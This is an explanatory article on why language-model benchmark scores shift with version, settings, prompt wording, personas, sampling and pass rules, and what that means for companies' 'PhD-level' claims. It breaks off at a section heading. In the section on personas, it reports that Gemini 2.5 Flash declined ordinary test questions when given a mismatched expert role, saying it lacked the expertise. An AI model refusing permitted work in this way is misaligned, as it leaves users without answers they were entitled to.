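# Why language model performance varies with version, settings and prompt, and what that does to claims of PhD-level ability

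## What "PhD-level" claims say and how they are tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. One model can draft a letter, fix software and answer a chemistry exam question, which makes its ability hard to summarize, so the companies that build these models have often compared it to levels of formal education.

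Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed PhD-level ability for GPT-5 at its launch on 7 August 2025. According to the livestream transcript in Marcus's *GPT-5* (2025), an essay hostile to the launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4o, maybe, to a college student. The Associated Press' *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". He had been a little more careful in an earlier briefing, where, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he called GPT-5 the first model that "really feels like" talking to such an expert. In a passage about tone of voice, OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), hopes that using the model will feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with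 PhD-level intelligence". Mockery began the same day, when the sociologist Kieran Healy published a chat in which GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry".

### The phrase since 2024

OpenAI had been using the comparison for at least fourteen months by then. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth's engineering school that computers might in the coming years show PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks", as Golec (2024) reported in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*. When pressed for a date, she said a year and a half. She also compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. The following summer, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student instead.

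Neither ladder came with a definition of "PhD-level". A columnist in the student newspaper The Dartmouth guessed in July 2024 that the phrase meant a better score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's next big release supported the guess. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the model o1 in September 2024, claims that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that people use to compare models. OpenAI had recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 scored higher. The company added that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some of the problems that a PhD ought to be able to solve. A companion post, quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, was about as specific, comparing a forthcoming model with PhD students on "challenging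 benchmark tasks" in three sciences.

The claims made in 2025 were broader. When Elon Musk unveiled xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July, he called it "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) reported that Musk restricted this to academic questions and conceded that the model might at times lack common sense and had not yet discovered any new physics. Altman's "anything" claim, made four weeks later, had no such qualification. In November, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* credited Gemini 3 Pro with "PhD-level reasoning" and cited two benchmark scores in support: 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, and 91.9% on the GPQA Diamond test.

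OpenAI's most ambitious claim for GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than a degree. AGI loosely means a system that equals people across intellectual work as a whole. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

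### GPQA Diamond

When a company has given a number alongside a "PhD-level" claim, it has usually been a score on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI based its claim for o1 on that test, and Google cited it for Gemini 3 Pro. The GPT-5 launch announcement gives a score of 88.4%, which belongs to GPT-5 pro, the variant that reasons longest. Fortune (2025), covering Google's release, applied the label to the test itself, describing GPQA Diamond as a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning. Read together, the company's claim and the magazine's description are circular: the model reasons at PhD level because it did well on a test of PhD-level reasoning. Nor do they explain what the questions are like.

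GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and colleagues introduced the test in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those fields, each with four options and one correct answer (Steel.dev, *GPQA Diamond*). According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, Rein and colleagues created it for experiments on "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. They needed questions with definite answers that a specialist could establish but a clever outsider could not.

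Other experts in the same field attempted each question to check that the intended answer was right and that a competent person could reach it. Skilled people from outside the field also attempted it, with free use of the web, to check whether anyone could simply look it up. According to Steel.dev's account of the paper, the outsiders spent more than half an hour on a question and got only 34% right. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so the questions are "Google-proof" in the sense that web searches and half an hour of effort took skilled non-specialists only nine points above chance. The experts got 65%, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards.

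Diamond is the part of GPQA with the strictest selection rule. Its 198 questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, according to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). The experts' 65% score comes from the wider pool. LabIndex gives them 81.3% on the Diamond questions alone, but the selection rule itself pushes that figure up, since a question the experts got wrong had little chance of being included. OpenAI's recruited PhDs, who had played no part in the selection, scored just under 70%, according to a press report that Human Progress quotes.

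These figures are sometimes confused with one another. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely used public version of the test, lists a human baseline of 69.7% and credits it to the original paper, though the number matches the score of OpenAI's recruits. A model that scores 72% on Diamond therefore passes one published "PhD level" baseline and falls nine points short of another. LabIndex cites an estimate that between 5% and 10% of the questions are faulty, which would put the highest meaningful score near 95%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) showed the best models at roughly that level in September 2026.

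### One question through a test run

One of the physics questions, paraphrased, is how large the energy difference between two quantum states must be for a physicist to tell them apart cleanly, if one state lasts about a billionth of a second and the other about ten times as long. The four options range from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts.

The question can be solved with the uncertainty principle. A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy spread over a width of about ħ/τ, where ħ is a constant, roughly 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The width is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the other. Only the largest option, 10⁻⁴, exceeds these widths, so it is the answer. A physicist who remembers the relation can work this out in two lines. Someone who doesn't must first realize that whether the energies can be told apart depends on the states'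 lifetimes, and a search engine is unlikely to help much with that.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does on this question and the other 197. A company can change the model behind a product name, so the evaluator picks a **snapshot**, a fixed, dated version. In the results that Inspect Evals published in December 2025, the snapshot is claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which ends with its date. Google's entry in the same list, gemini-3-pro-preview, has no date in its name.

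A program puts the four options in some order, letters them A to D, and inserts them with the question into a **prompt template**, the fixed wording that surrounds every question in the test. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a write-up of the company's procedure, describes shuffling the options by a fixed rule, so that each question looks the same in every run. In one example in the Inspect Evals documentation, the model is told to reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. By default, though, the same package uses chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its working before answering. The research group Epoch AI also uses chain-of-thought, and gives the model no worked examples to imitate (a "zero-shot" test).

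A **system prompt**, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user often cannot see, may come before the template. Epoch AI leaves it empty. Companies that sell chatbots generally do not, so the model may start from different text in the test than in the product.

A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word) a probability, and the **temperature** setting controls how much randomness enters the choice among them. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 91% and 9% at T = 0.6, the value Liquid AI uses. As T approaches zero, the more likely word's probability approaches 100%. Epoch AI uses the default temperature set by the model's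 provider.

Many recent models also have a setting for **reasoning effort**, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra has five levels. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scored it 43 at the lowest level and 57 at the highest on an index that combines several benchmarks. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum effort for the 2024 announcement, and the models in the GPT-5 announcement at high effort.

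The last piece is the **harness**, or scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. For GPQA, it usually only passes the question in and the reply out, with no web search or calculator. This is what OpenAI meant by "without tools" beside the 88.4%. In programming tests, the harness does much more, such as opening files and running code.

The model then writes its response. For the question about quantum states, that might be a page about lifetimes and energy widths that ends with "Answer: A". A short program searches the text for that closing pattern, extracts the letter and ignores the rest. If the letter matches the key, the question counts as correct. A sound derivation that ends in the wrong format earns nothing, and weaker models make this formatting error often enough to affect their scores. Epoch AI measured scores between 13% and 15% for three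 older models, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because their replies did not follow the required format.

The score is the percentage of the model's letters that match the answer key. Inspect Evals reports 71.7% for the Claude snapshot, or 142 matches out of 198, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The standard error measures how much the score might vary with a different sample of similar questions. For a single pass the formula is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share correct and n the number of questions, so with only 198 questions the error cannot be very small. Evaluators often ask every question several times and average the results. Liquid AI uses five attempts, which makes 990 replies, and Epoch AI runs the test sixteen times for most models. The percentage is also an average over subjects. OpenAI's 77.3% for o1, counting one answer per question, combined 92.8% in physics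 with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry.

### What a score belongs to

The **configuration** is everything the evaluator set for the test, from the snapshot to the harness, and the company whose servers ran the model. A different configuration can give a different score for what looks like the same model. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model sixteen times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not tell which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

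A gap that size seems to be unusual for this test. Epoch AI later took one leading model from each of eight developers, compared the published GPQA scores with its own runs, and found no significant difference for any of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%; for Grok 4, the figures were 87.5% and 87%. Outsiders can therefore reproduce most of the companies' numbers.

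The scores measure one configuration on 198 multiple-choice questions in three sciences. Altman's claim was about GPT-5 as a whole and covered "anything, any area you need". On launch day, the name GPT-5 referred to a quick model, a slower reasoning model, a program that chose between them, and smaller versions for users who had reached their limit. The BBC applied the description to ChatGPT in its headline, and in ordinary talk people apply it to "AI". Inferring Altman's claim from the scores requires generalizing from a single configuration to all the ways people run the model, and from those 198 questions to whatever an expert might have to deal with.

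## How the wording and layout of a prompt change the score

The prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to change, and evaluators have not settled on a standard one. Epoch AI found that four popular testing programs each use a different template for GPQA Diamond, though the questions and options are the same. The template from EleutherAI, a research group, ends with "Let's think step by step". In one of OpenAI's two templates, the model must put its answer on the last line in a set form, and in the other it must give only the letter. The programs' default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

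**Prompt sensitivity** is the change in a language model's answers when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but the meaning does not. A human candidate would treat these versions as the same exam, but a model may not. This matters for claims of expertise because a physicist's knowledge of quantum states doesn't depend on whether the option letters have brackets around them.

### Why small changes reach the answer

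Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into **tokens**, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, and replaces each one with a number. The model works on this sequence of numbers rather than on letters.

Two texts that look alike to a reader can become different sequences of tokens. Many tokenizers have separate entries for "February" with and without a space in front of it, as *Say Anything but This* (2026) explains, and the model treats them as different units. Capitalized and lower-case forms of a word can also get unrelated representations, according to research cited in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026). Typos do more damage, since "doctor" may be a single familiar token while "doctro" splits into fragments that the model has seldom seen together. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that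 such errors tend to do more harm with tokenizers that keep words whole than with those that use smaller pieces.

Layout affects the score for a different reason, which is that a model trained to continue text picks up on anything that helps to predict what comes next, including an option's position and letter. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A when "heat" was option A, but it kept answering A, with a probability of 56% to 68%, when the testers moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn. Testers who used only the original order would have credited it with knowing the answer. Earlier work cited in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) traced this kind of bias to models favoring certain answer letters regardless of the text that follows them. GPQA Diamond is especially exposed because its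 source file always lists the correct answer first, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). If an evaluator forgot to shuffle the options, a model that always answered A would get full marks.

Ordinary words can be cues too. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) generated puzzles about people standing in a line, with questions such as whether Amy is in front of Dan. GPT-4.1 got 93% of them right. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind" in the same puzzles, it got 71% right. It answered "yes" to 78% of the reworded puzzles, although "yes" was correct for only half.

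*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes the mechanism behind prompt sensitivity as still poorly understood. It finds that the template has more influence than the question on the raw scores from which a model's word probabilities are calculated. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the instability by measuring how combinations of words affect the answer. For the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, they take the model's score with both words present, subtract the score with only "green" and the score with only "hand", and add back the score with neither. The result is the effect of combining the two words, beyond what each contributes separately.

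One of their examples asks which animal does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. The model answered "dogs", but when they changed "Answers" in the template to "ANSWERS", it answered "chickens". The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" dropped from 0.52 to slightly below zero. The effects of most of the important combinations changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. The effects are defined to add up to the model's score, so they show which word combinations account for the instability but not what in the network causes it.

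Across 50 models, Qin and colleagues found that larger models and those further trained on instructions were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Sensitivity was also lower when the prompt included worked examples, and in models that use the whole network for every token rather than only selected parts of it.

### Brittlebench

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues showed that changing only the capital letters, spaces or separators in a prompt could significantly change a model's performance. Many people then assumed that the problem would disappear as models became larger and better.

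Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption at Meta in *Brittlebench*, and revised their results in October 2026. They altered the questions in eight existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Six are multiple-choice: GPQA, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K, which consists of math word problems, and HumanEval, which asks for short programs. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

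There were four kinds of change:

- **Word-level changes** introduced typos, dropped small words such as "of", split or merged words, or scattered extra spaces.
- **Padding** put five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Added context** gave the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- **Paraphrases**, which GPT-4o wrote, changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

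The software gave every word a 50% chance of getting a typo, but the questions generally remained answerable. GPT-5 checked 2,400 of the riskiest alterations and found five that destroyed information needed for the answer. Its judgments mostly agreed with those of three human experts.

For each kind of change, Romanou and colleagues report how far the most harmful version lowered the original score, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 originally scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. The table gives the drops in percentage points, with the weakest open-weight model for comparison.

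| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.6 | 5.1 | 11.5 |

Damaged words lowered the scores of every model, including the two commercial ones. Padding lowered scores much more for the open-weight models. Adding a few quotation marks around the question cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9% and lowered the score of one Qwen model by 16.5 points.

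Ten of the changes each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, although they have little in common, ranging from spaces around punctuation to a full paraphrase. These similar drops could come from a difference between batches of runs rather than from the wording.

On HumanEval, one of the two open-ended tests, word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37% to 1% because the model copied the broken words from the prompt into its programs. It wrote "numbe r" instead of "number", so the program would not run even though its logic was sound. On GSM8K, the other open-ended test, added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by almost 12 points.

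The changes affect some models more than others, so they can also reorder a leaderboard. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though many of the shifts were minor. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is 1 when the order is the same and 0.94 when two neighbors among six models swap places. It averaged 0.91 for changes to spaces around punctuation. For changes to line breaks it averaged 0.63, roughly the value when one model moves three places.

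Romanou and colleagues also tested whether reasoning step by step makes a model more robust. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 prompts with typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points when the model answered directly and by 2.38 when it reasoned first. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but most of the drop remained. The altered text also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, so a misreading at the start may have affected the answer.

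### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers while barely changing the average score. On the puzzles about people in a line, GPT-5-mini scored 70% with the original wording and 72% with an equivalent one, but Jiang and Zhai counted 278 right answers that became wrong and 314 wrong answers that became right.

Brittlebench captures such reversals with a measure based on variance. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. With D standing for the question and P for the version of the prompt, the variation in Y splits into two parts:

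Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the variation between questions, or how much the share of correct answers across all versions differs from question to question. The second is the variation within questions, or how often the answer to the same question goes from right to wrong as the wording changes. **Brittleness** is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each worded four ways, and gets them right under 4, 3, 1 and 0 of the wordings. Half of its 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shares correct for each question are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.5. Their squared distances from that average are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25, and the mean of these, 0.156, is the variance between questions. The variance within a question is the share correct times the share wrong, which gives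 0, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0, or 0.094 on average. Brittleness is the within-question share of the total variance, 0.094 / 0.25, or 37.5%.

Romanou and colleagues found that brittleness was around half for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones. It was also above half on GPQA and MMLU when they pooled the models by test. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models know about the same amount of the material and differ mainly in how robust they are to wording. Guessing could also contribute, at least on GPQA, since a model that doesn't know the answer may choose a different letter each time the text changes.

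Chance can produce the same pattern without any effect of wording. Suppose a model were unaffected by wording but had a 75% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Its results would vary between versions of the same question, but with enough versions its average score would hardly differ from one question to another, so its brittleness would be close to 100%. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance, which is why they call their figure an upper bound. The problem should be smaller for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero.

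### Ordinary templates and reasoning models

Epoch AI found much less variation on a different kind of test. It ran gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort, with various prompt templates and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Scores also varied by about that much when nothing in the setup changed. Six points is about twelve questions on this 198-question test, so a real effect of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Epoch concludes that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests like this one, though it mattered more in the past.

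The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI swapped one sensible template for another, while the largest drops for GPT-5 and Claude in Brittlebench came from text that no evaluator would use on purpose. Claude lost less than half a point when the prompt was cleanly paraphrased. Brittlebench's figures for careless typing are therefore a poor guide to how much a company could gain by rewording an official test.

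Reasoning effort also differed, and it seems to matter a lot for clean text. In Jiang and Zhai's line puzzles, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79% of reworded pairs without reasoning and 99% with high effort. The high-effort figure dropped to 67% on the longest puzzles, which had 2,048 people in the line and also differed in presentation. GPT-5's large drops in Brittlebench came from its minimal setting, which Romanou and colleagues say many evaluators use to save computing. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only a little, which suggests that more thinking helps a model less when the words themselves are damaged.

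Results on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, fit with this. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 LSAT questions with three prompts. One asked for the answer, one told the model it was an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method, and one required only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a difference, but the choice of prompt also had no significant effect on two small models that scored around 60%.

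A prompt effect can easily appear by chance. On a separate exam of only 77 questions, one of these small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

GPT-5 at minimal effort gave matching answers to 86% of reworded pairs in the line puzzles. Chance may account for some of the mismatches, because Jiang and Zhai used the provider's default sampling settings, which normally leave some randomness in a model's answers. Reporting the version that lowers the score most in each group, as Brittlebench does, also tends to exaggerate the effect of wording, because the lowest of several noisy scores will tend to be low partly by chance.

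The scoring method can also exaggerate sensitivity to the prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They first scored the open models' multiple-choice answers in a traditional way, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the options. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% on the ARC science questions, depending on the template. Hua and colleagues then let the model write its answers and had a second language model judge whether each one matched the correct answer in meaning. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. They argue that rigid scoring often rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form, and that a new template mainly changes the form.

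This argument may apply to part of Brittlebench, which extracts the answer from inside a fixed marker in the model's reply. In the step-by-step experiment, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where this extraction failed. Claude's score fell by 2.79 points there, compared with between 4.3 and 6.5 points for the same three changes in the main results. Differences in how they averaged over tests could also explain some of that gap.

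Some of the problem remains even with better scoring, mostly on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from the test under all twelve templates. Only 52% of the questions got the same mark every time, compared with 86% for ARC. They had turned off randomness in the choice of words, so the templates must have caused the differences. A small model's overall score on GPQA Diamond can stay steady across templates even when it gets different questions right.

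### Telling the model that it is an expert

If a model's answers depend on cues in the text, it seems reasonable to tell it that it is an expert. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published user guides that recommend assigning the model a role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, December 2025), a Wharton School study, tested this advice on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 300 questions about engineering, law and chemistry from a harder version of MMLU. Some prompts called the model a world-class expert in physics, law or another field. Others called it a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

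On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably raised scores compared with a prompt without a persona, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain, of almost ten points, came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child. With so many comparisons, an occasional significant result is likely to arise by chance. On the second test, no expert persona significantly improved the scores of five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained nearly nine points with the engineer persona.

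Personas lowered scores more easily than they raised them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that the toddler prompt reduced accuracy in four of the six models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to play an expert from the wrong field, it declined to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A benchmark would count those refusals as wrong answers. Small models can fare even worse. The persona in Brittlebench lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 15 points.

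Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, dispute the idea that expert personas make no difference. In their tests, an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, where the model has to recall facts, from 71.6% to 68.0%. Accuracy fell in all four groups of subjects, and shorter personas did less harm. On open-ended tasks, where the model has to compose a reply, the personas improved ratings in five of eight categories, including writing, science questions and extracting information from a text.

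The gain from adding a persona may depend partly on who rates the answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles, with a language model as the judge. Overall, the differences between persona and plain prompts were small. Personas did best on requests for advice in medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt often did better on requests to explain a concept. The judge did not know which prompt had produced each answer, but automated judging is imperfect, and a reply can sound more like a doctor's without being more accurate.

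Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues reported more favorable evidence in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine models on 27 tasks, and expert personas usually helped or had no significant effect, according to the summary in *mimeo* (2026). Taken together, the studies give little reason to expect that telling a model it holds a doctorate will raise its GPQA score. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

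The averages again hide changes in individual answers. Basil and colleagues note that a persona can dramatically help or hurt on a particular question, much as polite and commanding prompts did in the first report of their series. They still advise people to try several prompts for their own specific task.

### Whether the best prompt stays the best

Trying several prompts and keeping the one that scores highest only works if that prompt would score highest again. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, GSM8K and MMLU, and ranked them on three small open models. They repeated the ranking with five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions.

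The prompt that won most often came first in between one and four of the five samples, depending on the model, the test and the sample size. With 200 questions per sample, the least stable case was Mistral 7B on MMLU, where each of the five samples had a different winner. Larger samples generally made the full rankings more alike, but did not reliably settle first place. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, the rankings from samples of 200 agreed closely, at 0.86 on the scale where 1 means the same order, yet four different prompts came first. The bad prompts consistently did badly, but the good ones scored so close together that a few questions could change which came first.

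The study used small models and only five samples per setting. Because the samples contained different questions, it shows how the winning prompt depends on the choice of questions, but it does not measure the randomness in a model's replies. Still, 200 questions is about the size of GPQA Diamond. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on a test that small and reports the highest score is partly reporting luck, and should expect a somewhat lower score from the same prompt on new questions.

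Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested how far such choices could distort a leaderboard. They studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting rather than writing replies, and had three language models write around 40 prompts for each of 11 datasets. By giving one embedding model its best prompts and the others their worst, they could put any of the six in first place, including the one that normally came last. When they assumed that only one developer picked its best prompts and the rest kept the standard ones, one model moved from fifth to third.

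Some published scores understated what a model could do because the standard prompt suited it badly, but most models had published scores above their median score across the prompts that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried. They compare this to researchers running several analyses and publishing the most favorable one, and stress that it need not involve any intent to mislead. Trying a few prompts takes almost no effort and could add as much as ten points, and readers can't tell from a single published score how many prompts the developer tried.

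## Why the same prompt gives different answers, and how they are counted

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Even after choosing a template, an evaluator therefore has to decide how many times to ask each question and how to count answers that differ. These decisions can change a score more than most rewordings of the prompt do. They also matter for claims of expertise, because a physicist who has solved a problem once can normally solve it again.

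### Random choice and rounding

Much of the variation comes from **sampling**, in which the software randomly picks each token according to the model's probabilities. Each chosen token becomes part of the text and affects the probabilities of every later one, so a long response has many points where runs can diverge. Suppose that halfway through a physics problem, a model gives the right formula a probability of 80% and a wrong one 20%. About one run in five will continue from the wrong formula and, unless the model corrects the mistake, end with the wrong answer.

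At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token rather than drawing one at random, yet the same prompt often gets different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending one of Alibaba's Qwen models the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

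The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because adding 0.1 to such a large number leaves it unchanged after rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the sums can change which one ranks higher.

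The order of the additions changes because a server handles requests from several users together, in a **batch**, and the software divides up the work differently for small and large batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can change with the number of other people using the service, even though none of their text gets into the answer. Engineers often blame the many cores of a graphics chip, which work at the same time and may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found this explanation mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same result each time.

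When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 replies about Feynman came out identical. The change slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The change also has to be made on the server, so evaluators who use a commercial model over the internet can't make it themselves.

Reasoning models are especially likely to give different answers to the same prompt because they write a lot before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that small rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change a reasoning model's accuracy. Changing the batch size or the number of chips can be enough to cause these rounding differences.

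### Pass rules

A **pass rule** turns several attempts at a question into one mark. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly on one attempt, and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chances of passing are as follows.

| Rule | Chance of passing | With p = 60% and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | p | 60% |
| At least one of k right | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99% |
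| Majority of k right | sum of C(k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ over every i above k/2 | 68% |
| All k right | pᵏ | 8% |

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k attempts are correct. For the majority rule, the chances of getting exactly three, four and five right are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%. For the at-least-one rule, the model fails only if it gets all five wrong, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Researchers usually write the at-least-one rule as pass@k and the all-right rule as pass^k.

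The at-least-one rule makes sense when something other than the model can identify a correct answer. A programmer can run five candidate programs through a set of tests and keep the one that works, but someone who asks a chatbot five times about a drug interaction has no such check. On a multiple-choice test, the rule also rewards guessing. Blind guessing among four options has a 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, chance of producing the right answer at least once in five attempts. Under this rule, guessing would therefore score higher than the just under 70% that OpenAI's recruited PhDs got on GPQA Diamond.

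Majority voting raises a model's chance of answering correctly if that chance is above 50% and lowers it if it is below. Over five attempts, a 60% chance rises to 68%, while a 40% chance falls to 32%. A looser version, often called consensus, accepts the most common answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompting Science Report 1* that on a question with four options, 26 correct replies out of 100 can be enough.

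How much the rule affects the score on a whole test depends on whether the model fails the same questions every time. A model that always got the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong would score 60% under all four rules. A second model with a 60% chance on every question would also average 60% on single attempts, but would score 99% under the most lenient rule and 8% under the strictest. You could use the first model safely once you had learned which questions it fails, but the second could fail any question.

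Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Sierra, which made the customer service test τ-bench, reported that early agents based on GPT-4 completed under half of the tasks, and about a quarter when they had to succeed at the same task eight times in a row. If every task had been a coin flip, they would have succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than one task in 200. The agents must have completed some tasks reliably and others almost never.

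### A hundred attempts at each question

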